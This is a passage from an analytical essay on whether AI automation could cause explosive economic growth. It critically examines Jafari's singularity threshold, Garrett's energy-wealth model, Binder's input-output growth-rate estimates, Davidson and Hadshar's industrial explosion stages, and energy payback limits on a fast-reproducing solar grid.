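More capable AI can also earn money that buys more compute. Jafari and colleagues capture this by adding two percentages. The first is how much capability's growth rate rises when capability rises by 1% and resources stay fixed. The second is how much that rate rises when capital rises by 1% and buys more compute, data and energy. They consider a singularity possible if the sum exceeds 1% and no physical limit constrains growth, and they rule one out if the sum is 1% or less.

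Adding the two percentages makes sense only if capital rises by 1% whenever capability rises by 1%. Suppose the percentages are 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for capital. They add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold. But if 1% more capability brings in only 0.4% more capital, the combined feedback is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the sum gives a false warning.

They also argue that borrowing limits and rising prices for chips and power keep capital from growing faster than exponentially, which further undermines the threshold. Exponential growth is finite at every date, so by the integral test, capital growth could speed up progress but could not create a singularity. A singularity would require the first percentage to exceed 1 on its own.

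They also work through a case without those limits, in which capital becomes infinite at a definite date. They conclude that capability would stay finite if the first percentage were at most 1, but their equations make the total effort up to that date infinite. When the percentage is exactly 1, the logarithm of capability rises in step with total effort, so capability also becomes infinite.

### Whether anyone could observe it

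The integral test is a general theorem about growth. Applying it to AI requires knowing Φ. Jafari and colleagues do not estimate Φ from real data, but they propose a way to do so. An AI company would log benchmark scores over time and plot the logarithm of capability's growth rate against the logarithm of capability. The slope estimates the exponent p, and a slope reliably above 1 would be a warning sign.

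Distinguishing a slope of 1.2 from a slope of 1 would take about 155 independent observations by their formula, if the noise in the growth rate is as large as the spread in capability (both in logarithms). That allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. A slope above 1 also doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. When Φ is I ln I, the slope is above 1 wherever ln I is positive, yet capability stays finite at every date.

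The capability score is the larger difficulty. For each benchmark, it uses the logarithm of the system's error divided by the lowest achievable error. These logarithms are averaged across benchmarks, and capability is how far the average has fallen since a reference date. Anyone with benchmark results could calculate the score, although the lowest achievable error is often a guess.

A score defined this way has a maximum, so it can never be infinite. If a system's error on the reference date is eight times the minimum, its capability can rise by at most ln 8, or about 2.1. The paper's main theorems concern infinite capability, although its definition of a singularity also includes a finite score whose growth rate becomes infinite. Ord's measure, the average time between mistakes, has no maximum. Whether capability can become infinite therefore depends on which measure the modeller picks.

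The slope has a similar problem because it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose capability grows exponentially, so the slope is 1, and the score is now 2. If the zero had been one unit lower, the score would be 3 and the same progress would give a slope of 1.5. If it had been one unit higher, the score would be 1 and the slope 0.5. Changing the units doesn't affect the slope, but Jafari and colleagues are wrong to claim the same of changing the zero. The effect becomes small only when the score is much larger than the shift, which is too late for an early warning.

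### Garrett's model of civilisation

Tim Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, introduced a model of the energy loop for the whole of civilisation in *Are there basic physical constraints on future anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide?* (2008), adapting equations for the growth of snowflakes and cloud droplets. He compares civilisation to a child, who uses nearly all the energy in food to stay alive and a small surplus to grow. The larger body then needs more food every day. Civilisation likewise uses surplus energy to build roads, machines and networks, which need energy to keep running but also give access to more energy.

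Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, put this into one equation:

E = λW

E is the world's current rate of energy use. W, which Garrett calls wealth, is the inflation-adjusted sum of all economic output in history. The constant λ is the ratio of E to W, about 5.9 gigawatts per trillion 2010 dollars, or 5.9 watts of current energy use for every $1,000 of output ever produced.

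Since W grows each year by that year's GDP, Y, the equation also implies:

Y = (1/λ) dE/dt

GDP is therefore proportional to the increase in energy use, not its level. Dividing by E shows that energy use grows at a rate of λY/E, which corresponds to s/τ in the illustrative model. Y/E is output per unit of energy, a common measure of efficiency. In Garrett's model, greater efficiency makes energy use grow faster because civilisation can expand more with the energy it has. Garrett and colleagues calculate that growth of 2.4% a year from about 20 terawatts would add 480 gigawatts annually, equivalent to more than one large power station a day.

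*Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) concludes that GDP growth requires energy use to grow superexponentially, but the equation doesn't require this. If energy use grows exponentially at 2% a year, its annual increase also grows at 2%, and so does GDP. Energy use has to grow superexponentially only if GDP is to grow faster than energy use.

The main evidence is that λ has barely changed. Energy use about doubled between 1980 and 2017, while λ's average for each decade stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022) report a similar result for the fifty years after 1970 in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*. According to *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016), the model's validity as an economic tool depends only on this ratio being fixed.

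Critics have attacked the model since 2011, when *Climatic Change* printed Garrett's original article alongside two hostile commentaries. One was *Psychohistory revisited* (2011), by Cullenward, Schipper, Sudarshan and Howarth. In *Criticisms from Climatic Change* (2014), Garrett replies that both commentaries made an error similar to confusing speed with acceleration. He adds that Cullenward and colleagues reported failing to reproduce his results, but that he later learned they had not tried.

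Hanley (2025), in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*, finds that the ratio was far from constant before 1970, mainly because his estimates of earlier energy use are much lower. Garrett objects that Hanley compared countries' output by purchasing power instead of market exchange rates. Blair Fix, a reviewer, pointed out that the historical GDP series Garrett relies on for earlier centuries also uses purchasing power. The journal rejected Hanley's manuscript, partly because it was unclear, and invited him to resubmit a substantially revised version. Hanley accepts that the relationship appears to hold from 1970 onwards, and Nolthenius, in *A response to the Hanley submission critique*, confirms this with his own check.

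If the ratio holds only after 1970, the claim about all of history is doubtful, but the recent pattern still needs an explanation. Andrew Jarvis, who commented on the same manuscript, doubts that a sum of past GDP (W) can explain it. Nothing is subtracted from the sum for decay, so it counts a meal eaten in 1920 as wealth today. Garrett answers that adjusting for inflation already allows for decay. Garrett and colleagues also offer a more conventional defence. If a steady share of GDP goes into lasting capital, then capital is proportional to W, and energy use could actually be tracking capital.

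The two defences imply different outcomes for an economy whose energy use stops growing. If energy use strictly follows the sum of past GDP, real GDP must fall to zero. If it follows capital, people can keep producing and consuming as much as before, as long as they only replace capital that wears out. Garrett and colleagues allow for this second outcome, so they give up the strict equation in the case where it would matter most.

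Growth rates are a harder test than the ratio, because two series that both rise slowly and smoothly can keep a nearly constant ratio for decades without one driving the other. Between 1980 and 2010, a constant λ implied energy growth of 2.09% a year, close to the actual 1.98%. From 2010 to 2017, it implied that growth would rise to 2.40%, but growth fell to 1.60%. Garrett and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that small errors matter more over such a short period and that official statistics may have understated inflation. Their growth rates imply that λ fell by about 5% over those seven years.

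The mismatch should widen if GDP keeps growing at its average rate for the whole period, about 2.8% a year, which is faster than W grew. The growth rate of W will then rise towards 2.8%, and λ will keep falling unless growth in energy use speeds up to match. Garrett and colleagues accept that a sustained fall in λ would show economic output decoupling from energy use.

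## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

Garrett's model treats civilisation as a single body, so it cannot show whether a shortage of steel, machine tools or power stations would hold back everything else. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, divide the economy into industries and list what each buys from the others. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the same method to study how fast industry could prepare for war.

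### The Von Neumann growth rate

The calculation uses two matrices. Matrix A lists what each industry consumes to make a dollar's worth of output. Matrix B lists the capital each industry must hold to produce a dollar's worth of output a year. For example, A includes the coal burned in a furnace, while B includes the furnace.

Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes and all its industries grow at the same rate, g. If x is the list of their outputs, then:

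x = Ax + gBx

Output (x) has to replace the goods that production uses up (Ax) and supply the new capital that growth at rate g requires (gBx). The solution for g is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Only one mix of industries can sustain that rate.

Here is an invented economy with two industries:

| | To make $1 of energy | To make $1 of machines |
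|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machines used up | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Machines held as capital | $2.00 | $1.00 |

In matrix form, A = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.1]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 1]].

This economy uses energy only as an input, so energy output must equal 0.1 times itself plus 0.2 times machine output. The economy therefore makes $4.50 of machines for every $1 of energy. Production uses up $0.55 of those machines, which leaves $3.95 for new capital. The two industries together hold $6.50 of machines, so the growth rate g is 3.95/6.50, or about 0.61 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.1 years.

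If engineers halved the capital that energy production needs, total capital would fall from $6.50 to $5.50, but g would rise only to about 0.72, because the machine industry holds most of the capital. Even if power stations needed no capital, g would be no higher than 0.88. Doubling the growth rate would require halving the capital needs of both industries.

The equation leaves out depreciation. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to replace them before it could expand, and g would fall from 0.61 to 0.51.

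The growth rate g does not depend on prices, so it can be calculated from dollar figures even though automation would change prices enormously. If the price of energy doubled, the entries in the table would change, but a ton of steel would still take the same amount of electricity to make, and g would be the same.

### American industry without workers

In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017 and allowing for depreciation. If labour were free and factories kept their present schedules, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. If factories ran around the clock except for normal maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate would be 0.85. If they never stopped, it would be 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rates. Results for other rich countries are similar.

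Replacing workers costs money, so he adds a robot industry and a computing industry. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works day and night. At $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in about six weeks.

Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, so a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He says it would pay for itself in about a week, but at the $70,000 a year he assumes a worker costs, it would take two to three weeks.

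These costs lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.85 to 0.79. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up just 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under eleven months to about eighteen. This contradicts the claim in his later essay that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly. It is quite possible that the computing estimate is off by a factor of ten, since the range he cites for the brain spans four orders of magnitude.

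The table below adds his other assumptions one at a time. All rates are per year.

| Assumption added | Around the clock, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and installation take time | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume some of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

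Before accounting for consumption, the economy doubles every 1.2 years with stops for maintenance and about every nine months without them. Consumption lengthens these doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

Binder holds technology fixed and assumes that the economy already has the ideal mix of industries. The rates before consumption are therefore the highest that 2017 production methods could sustain.

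These estimates are not forecasts. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. Most economists forecast far slower growth, and Binder interprets this as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen.

Automation might also be only nearly complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before running short of labour. That much growth would be possible only if most of those workers could learn the remaining task.

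### Construction time, ore and oil

Delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, output grows almost fivefold in two years, so a machine that sits in an unfinished factory for that long loses most of the contribution it could have made. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders install materials gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

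Growth on this scale would also force miners to use poorer ore. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that supplying an economy five times larger would require twice as much mining capital per tonne of copper, and one ten times larger would require more than three times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Extracting it would mean breaking down the rock chemically, which would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

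Even so, he finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much. These estimates cover the first few doublings and are little guide to an economy a thousand times larger.

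Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that producers could still recover. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that doubled every year would therefore face a serious oil shortage within about two years. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

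The doubled capital requirement in the table is meant to cover both poorer ore and the replacement of fossil fuels, but it looks too low to cover replacing fossil fuels. Binder's model of a fully electric economy at projected 2030 costs gives a round-the-clock rate, before construction delays, of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.70 in the table. His construction delays lower these rates to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, or a doubling every 19 to 21 months. Binder has also agreed with a critic that four hours of storage is not enough. A doubling time closer to two years than one is therefore the better estimate for an economy without fossil fuels, and Binder gives this estimate in his later essay.

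### Who would want all this output?

The consumption row of the table uses the Ramsey model, a standard economic method for working out how much a society should save. Consumption lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year in one column and from 0.95 to 0.57 in the other, so people still reinvest more than half of the output available for growth. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they reinvested only a fifth of an automated economy's output, the economy would grow at roughly 0.12 to 0.19 a year and double every four to six years.

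Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment much higher. Two countries of equal size might each be able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Companies would face similar pressure from their rivals.

One reader of the series objected that growth depends on how quickly people's demand for goods grows, and asked who would buy a car every other day. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output is machinery and buildings for other factories, so it could expand for a while without more consumer demand, though the owners would still need a reason to want the factories.

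Ordinary human wants could justify continued doubling for several years. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. People would need enough income to pay for it, which they might not have if machines did all the work. Beyond that point, continued doubling would depend on goals without a natural limit, such as winning an arms race. A lack of demand is a stronger objection to thousandfold growth than to tenfold growth.

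### The transition from today's economy

Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at anything like these rates. In the second part of his series, Binder asks how quickly the economy could change.

He begins with a simple case in which investors build a separate robotic economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they spent 13% of GDP on it every year, about the share that now goes into physical capital, total output would double in about five years. If they spent only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve. Once the robotic economy is running, it grows mostly by reinvesting its own output, so a smaller outside investment delays its growth but doesn't change its eventual growth rate.

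His more detailed model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at its present level. A planner with full knowledge of the future decides what to build. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and the planner can redirect other resources into them. Energy production grows more slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. With plants running around the clock, energy production doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and grows eightfold after 4.9.

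Construction delays and consumption lengthen the transition. If building takes half a year and people reinvest half of output, the first doubling of energy production takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If building takes a year and people reinvest 30% of output, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

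Real investment has no perfect planner, and investors might take time to recognise the opportunity. But they would probably have started building robots and automated factories before AI could do every job. Binder mentions both effects but does not model them.

Chip factories could also be a bottleneck during the transition. A commenter on the series thought they might be the main one, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chips are only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for the long lead times. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might not be visible in his tables because they group chipmaking into a broader industry.

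An input can make up a small share of output and still be hard to supply, so we also need to estimate how many chips the economy would need. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. At 130 workers per server, replacing all of them would take about 1.2 million servers and 15 gigawatts of power, or about 50 data centres the size of Colossus in 2025. Manufacturers could plausibly supply that many servers within a few years.

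However, the chip objection is strongest if the first AI systems able to replace workers are very inefficient. If AI workers needed 1,000 times more computing than Binder assumes, they would use 15 terawatts, more than four times the world's present electricity consumption. He accepts that computing needs on this scale could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly.

### Changing the production methods

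Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of the series, Binder lets companies switch methods, but only to ones that already exist or that American industry used in the past. He estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The change he is most confident about is removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Together with faster construction, this raises the round-the-clock rate to 0.88. He then considers three less certain changes:

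- AI could manage average plants more like the best ones.
- Manufacturers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so durability in the later years is worth almost nothing.
- Factories could use more robots and less specialised machinery, because Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage.

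All four changes together give about 1.28 a year.

Binder also looks at older methods. The growth rate that American industry could have sustained with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers saved labour by using more machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needs more workers per tonne than a modern one but less capital, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. For 97 industries whose products could be compared with those of earlier decades, Binder chose the best method from tables for five separate years between 1947 and 2017. Combining these methods with better management, less durable equipment and the removal of facilities for people gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

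These results are less reliable than those in the first part. Claude, an AI system, estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. The estimates of how easily labour can replace machinery come from small wage changes, but Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90%. He assumes AI would eliminate all regulatory delays, and he hasn't recalculated the effect of resource depletion. The doubling time of four to eight months also excludes consumption. If people reinvested half of output, it would be closer to 8 to 16 months.

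Construction time increasingly limits growth at these speeds. If an economy would grow at a rate of 1 per year with new capital starting work immediately, a half-year construction delay reduces that rate to 0.70. Making the capital ten times more productive then raises the rate to only about 2.65, less than a fourfold increase. More advanced technology could allow faster growth, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* points out that energy payback time would set another limit.

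### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar described a similar process a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and receive constant advice while other AI systems reorganise the factory. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and former office workers taking manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined increase to tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, a forum summary of the same work, suggests this could happen within a few years.

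A tenfold gain seems too high, because more productive workers would also need more materials and equipment, unless AI found ways to use less of both. In Binder's model, running every factory nonstop only slightly more than doubles the free-labour growth rate. His evidence on management also points to a smaller gain. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the best companies are three times as productive as the average, but in the government data Binder uses, a plant at the 90th percentile is about 50% more productive than average. Only a third of the spread between plants comes from causes that AI could plausibly address.

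The second stage begins when robots and other machines replace manual workers. A network of factories can make all the parts, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year.

They start with American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (they write "bn" for both figures, evidently by mistake). Replacing that capital would take about two years of output. Continuously reinvesting the output would double the capital in about 1.4 years. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour and faster construction, and better management to make growth two to four times faster. This is a simpler version of Binder's calculation, but it leaves out the mines, power stations and construction companies that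 manufacturing depends on.

Their other method asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, and building them quickly costs even more, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in robot production might reduce that to one year. They give this method less weight, and at one point describe the initial doubling time as "a few years". For comparison, the world's robot population last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods when their numbers doubled about every two years.

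The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build a wide range of structures. Smaller machines can generally reproduce faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. An engineer commenting on Binder's series calculated that a robotic machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. He noted that some processes, such as heating in ovens, do not speed up in the same way.

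### How learning would speed up the doublings

If robot technology stayed the same, the doubling time would too. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink because manufacturers learn from experience. Their calculation uses Wright's law, which holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Costs fall with experience much faster in some industries than in others. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar cite, halving the cost takes between 1 and 10 doublings for chemicals, between 2 and 10 for energy and about 3 for the economy as a whole. It takes only 0.2 for computer chips, which they regard as an outlier. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 for robots but has not published its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots would probably double in number one to five times before their cost halved and their growth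 rate doubled.

This is a case of the growth law dX/dt = aX^p. If halving the cost takes n doublings, the growth rate rises in proportion to X^(1/n), so p is 1 + 1/n. With an initial doubling time of one year, the results are:

| Doublings to halve the cost | p | Time until the formula reaches infinity | Doubling time after 9 doublings | Doubling time after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 years | 17 hours | under 1 second |
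| 3 | 1.33 | 4.3 years | 6.5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 5 | 1.2 | 7.2 years | 15 weeks | 6 days |

The last column corresponds to the growth that Davidson and Hadshar consider. They start with 100,000 humanoid robots and estimate that the Earth could power 10^14 of them with 5% of incoming sunlight, at 100 watts each. That is an increase of nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings. They conclude that doubling times could fall to days or weeks before energy ran out.

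But robots are only a small part of the capital that has to double. Factories, mines and power stations already exist in large numbers, so they have far fewer doublings left. Going from the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses now to 5% of incoming sunlight, about 10,000 terawatts, is a 500-fold increase, or nine doublings. If industry as a whole follows the same learning curve as the economy, its doubling time falls from a year to about six and a half weeks, not nine hours. All nine doublings would take 3.8 years, compared with nine years if the doubling time stayed at a year. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in other kinds of capital could slow the growth in robots.

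They also use animals to judge how fast a complex machine could reproduce. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The researcher Carl Shulman had used biology similarly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy, and he returned to the subject in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024).

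Shulman argues that once machines can do all physical and mental work, the size of the human population no longer limits growth. The economy can then grow as fast as machines can copy themselves, and he thinks a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate. He answers the objection that governments would block so much construction by arguing that some country would allow it. He expects that the United Arab Emirates would let the factories in if doing so could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that other countries would feel pressure to follow. Binder makes the same argument about American states.

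Some animals reproduce within days or weeks, so physics allows complex things to reproduce that fast. This is weaker evidence about how fast an industry could do so, because a rat eats food that other organisms have already made, while a self-reproducing industry would have to build its own energy supply.

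## Energy payback time as a limit on the speed of growth

An industry that builds its own energy supply can grow no faster than its energy payback time allows. In the energy feedback model, the growth rate is the share of energy reinvested divided by the payback time. That share cannot exceed 1, so if g is the growth rate and T is the payback time:

g ≤ 1/T

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days. An economy that ran only on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, so it would take at least a week to double, even if nothing else used energy.

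An industry can grow faster than this limit for a while if it gets energy from outside. The solar industry did so for years, according to *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016). Solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015, a continuous rate of 0.37. In 1992 the payback time was around five years, which allows a rate of only 0.2. Making new panels therefore took more energy than the existing ones delivered, and other power stations supplied the difference. In the paper's most realistic scenario, solar panels had delivered as much energy in total by about 2011 as had been used to make them. A whole economy could exceed the limit in this way only by burning stored fuel.

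They also found that the energy needed to make a solar power system fell by 12% to 13% each time installed capacity doubled. This is close to the arbitrary figure of 13% used in the earlier model of an energy feedback loop.

The energy payback time of photovoltaic systems is now about one year, depending on location, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) by Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. The institute's earlier estimates for a rooftop system ranged from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada, as reported in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021).

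These figures look better than they would in an economy that ran entirely on solar power. Published payback times usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, and that fuel contains about three times as much energy as the electricity. Louwen and colleagues project that polycrystalline systems will require 11.5 to 13.3 MJ of energy per watt of peak capacity and have payback times of 0.8 to 0.9 years. At the sunlight they assume, a watt of capacity delivers about 4.6 MJ of electricity a year, so without the fuel credit the payback time is 2.5 to 2.9 years. The right figure for an all-solar economy lies in between, because making panels would also take less energy if no fuel were burned to generate the factories' electricity.

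### Which industries limit growth today

In the fourth part of his series (June 2026), Binder calculates a payback time for each American industry. This is the time its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. Each payback time limits the growth of the whole economy, for the same reason that the energy payback time does. Here are some of his results, converted to days, for an automated economy on today's energy mix and for one that runs on solar electricity:

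| Industry | Payback, today's energy mix | Payback, all solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Solar electricity has an energy payback time of almost 1.6 years, which by itself would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The von Neumann growth rate in the bottom row is lower, at 0.48 a year, because the economy has to expand its other industries too. At that rate, the economy would double in about 17 months.

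Binder concludes that energy is the tightest bottleneck. This is clearly true of the solar economy, but energy limits growth much less on today's energy mix, where oil and gas extraction could double in about four weeks if nothing else held it back. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take five and a half months to double. Steel, machine tools and other capital goods would then limit growth.

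### The thermodynamic floor on materials

All these figures assume present technology. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. He therefore asks how short the energy payback time could become after decades of engineering. That time depends on how much material an energy system needs and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram.

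Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a kilogram of a material, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. Separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore, for example, takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram of metal. The minimum for steel is about 6.6 MJ. Typical production today takes 76 MJ for aluminium and 13 MJ for steel, but those figures include the fuel burned to generate electricity. The best aluminium and iron plants use at most about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

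In theory, the energy needed to produce other materials could fall further. Copper usually comes from sulphide ores, which release more energy when they react with oxygen than it takes to free the metal, so the theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero. Producing it still takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, largely because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium production also uses far more energy than its theoretical minimum, but every attempt to replace the current energy-intensive process has failed.

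Even if better chemistry brought every process in Binder's solar design to its theoretical minimum, the payback time would fall only three- or fourfold. Larger reductions have to come from using less material.

### A solar grid built to reproduce quickly

Most of the mass in a present-day panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. Since durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy, Binder designs every component to last only one year.

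His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out over the ground and fixes with steel staples. It has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and captures a different part of the spectrum. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and takes 4.1 MJ per square metre to make, about half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it generates the energy used to make the film alone in a little over a day.

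The main savings come from making the layers thinner, because thickness can vary by several orders of magnitude while the energy per kilogram of most materials varies much less. Panel makers have already cut silicon use from about 16 grams per watt of peak capacity in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, as Fraunhofer ISE reported in an earlier edition. The perovskite layers in Binder's panel weigh about 0.02 grams per watt.

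Cables must then collect the power, and a converter must raise its voltage. Higher voltage allows a thinner wire but needs taller towers, and the best compromise is around 500,000 volts. Over 1,000 kilometres, the electrical equipment takes more energy to build than the panels and batteries combined.

A battery tends to take more energy to build than it can hold, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain. This is because chemical bonds limit how much energy a material can store, and the strength of those bonds also largely determines how much energy it takes to make the material. Binder uses iron ore, which the battery turns into metallic iron as it charges and lets rust as it discharges. This battery takes about 3.8 MJ to build for each MJ it delivers per cycle, and it loses 45% of the energy put into it. Lithium-ion batteries waste much less energy but need about ten times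 as much material.

The table gives payback times in days for the complete system.

| Distance to users | No storage | With storage | With storage, every process at its theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because it lets the line carry a steady current. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and has to be large enough for the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor.

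These numbers are far from those of any system in use. Binder's local design without storage requires 0.15 MJ per watt of average output, more than 500 times less than the 80 to 90 MJ or so that Louwen and colleagues project for silicon systems. If the energy requirement continued to fall by 13% with each doubling of capacity, a 500-fold reduction would take about 45 doublings, but fewer than nine doublings of today's energy supply would be enough to cover all the world's land with panels. The estimate therefore depends on a radical redesign succeeding, and past improvements in silicon panels are little guide to whether it would.

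### Adding the factories

The payback times in the table include the energy used to smelt aluminium but not the energy used to build the smelter. A smelter that runs for decades spreads its construction energy over a large amount of metal. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most smelters are new and have produced very little, so the construction energy per tonne is higher.

Suppose a process uses an amount of energy e for each unit of product. Each machine makes r units a day and takes an amount of energy E to build. If output grows at a rate g, a stock of M machines must gain gM machines a day, which takes gME of energy. The stock makes Mr units a day, so the energy cost of each unit is:

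e + gE/r = e(1 + gb), where b = E/(re)

Binder calls b the breakeven time, which is how long a machine must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which embody about 62 terajoules. Its breakeven time is therefore about 16 days.

Adding up all the processes gives the full payback time, T₀ + Kg. T₀ is the payback time if factories were free. K is the sum, over all processes, of each one's contribution to T₀ multiplied by its breakeven time. At the maximum growth rate, g times the payback time equals 1:

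g(T₀ + Kg) = 1

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is:

g = (−T₀ + √(T₀² + 4K)) / 2K

For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 days squared. The square root of T₀² + 4K is 26.9 days, so g is (26.9 − 10.4)/(2 × 154), or about 0.054 a day. The power supply doubles in 13 days, compared with about 7 if the factories took no energy to build.

Aluminium smelting contributes the most to K, accounting for 2.97 days of the payback time before the smelters themselves are counted and about 5.4 days after. A process that uses very little energy directly can still matter if its factories take a lot of energy to build. Making silicon switches for the converters adds only 0.12 days to T₀, but it is the third-largest contributor to K because its breakeven time is 151 days.

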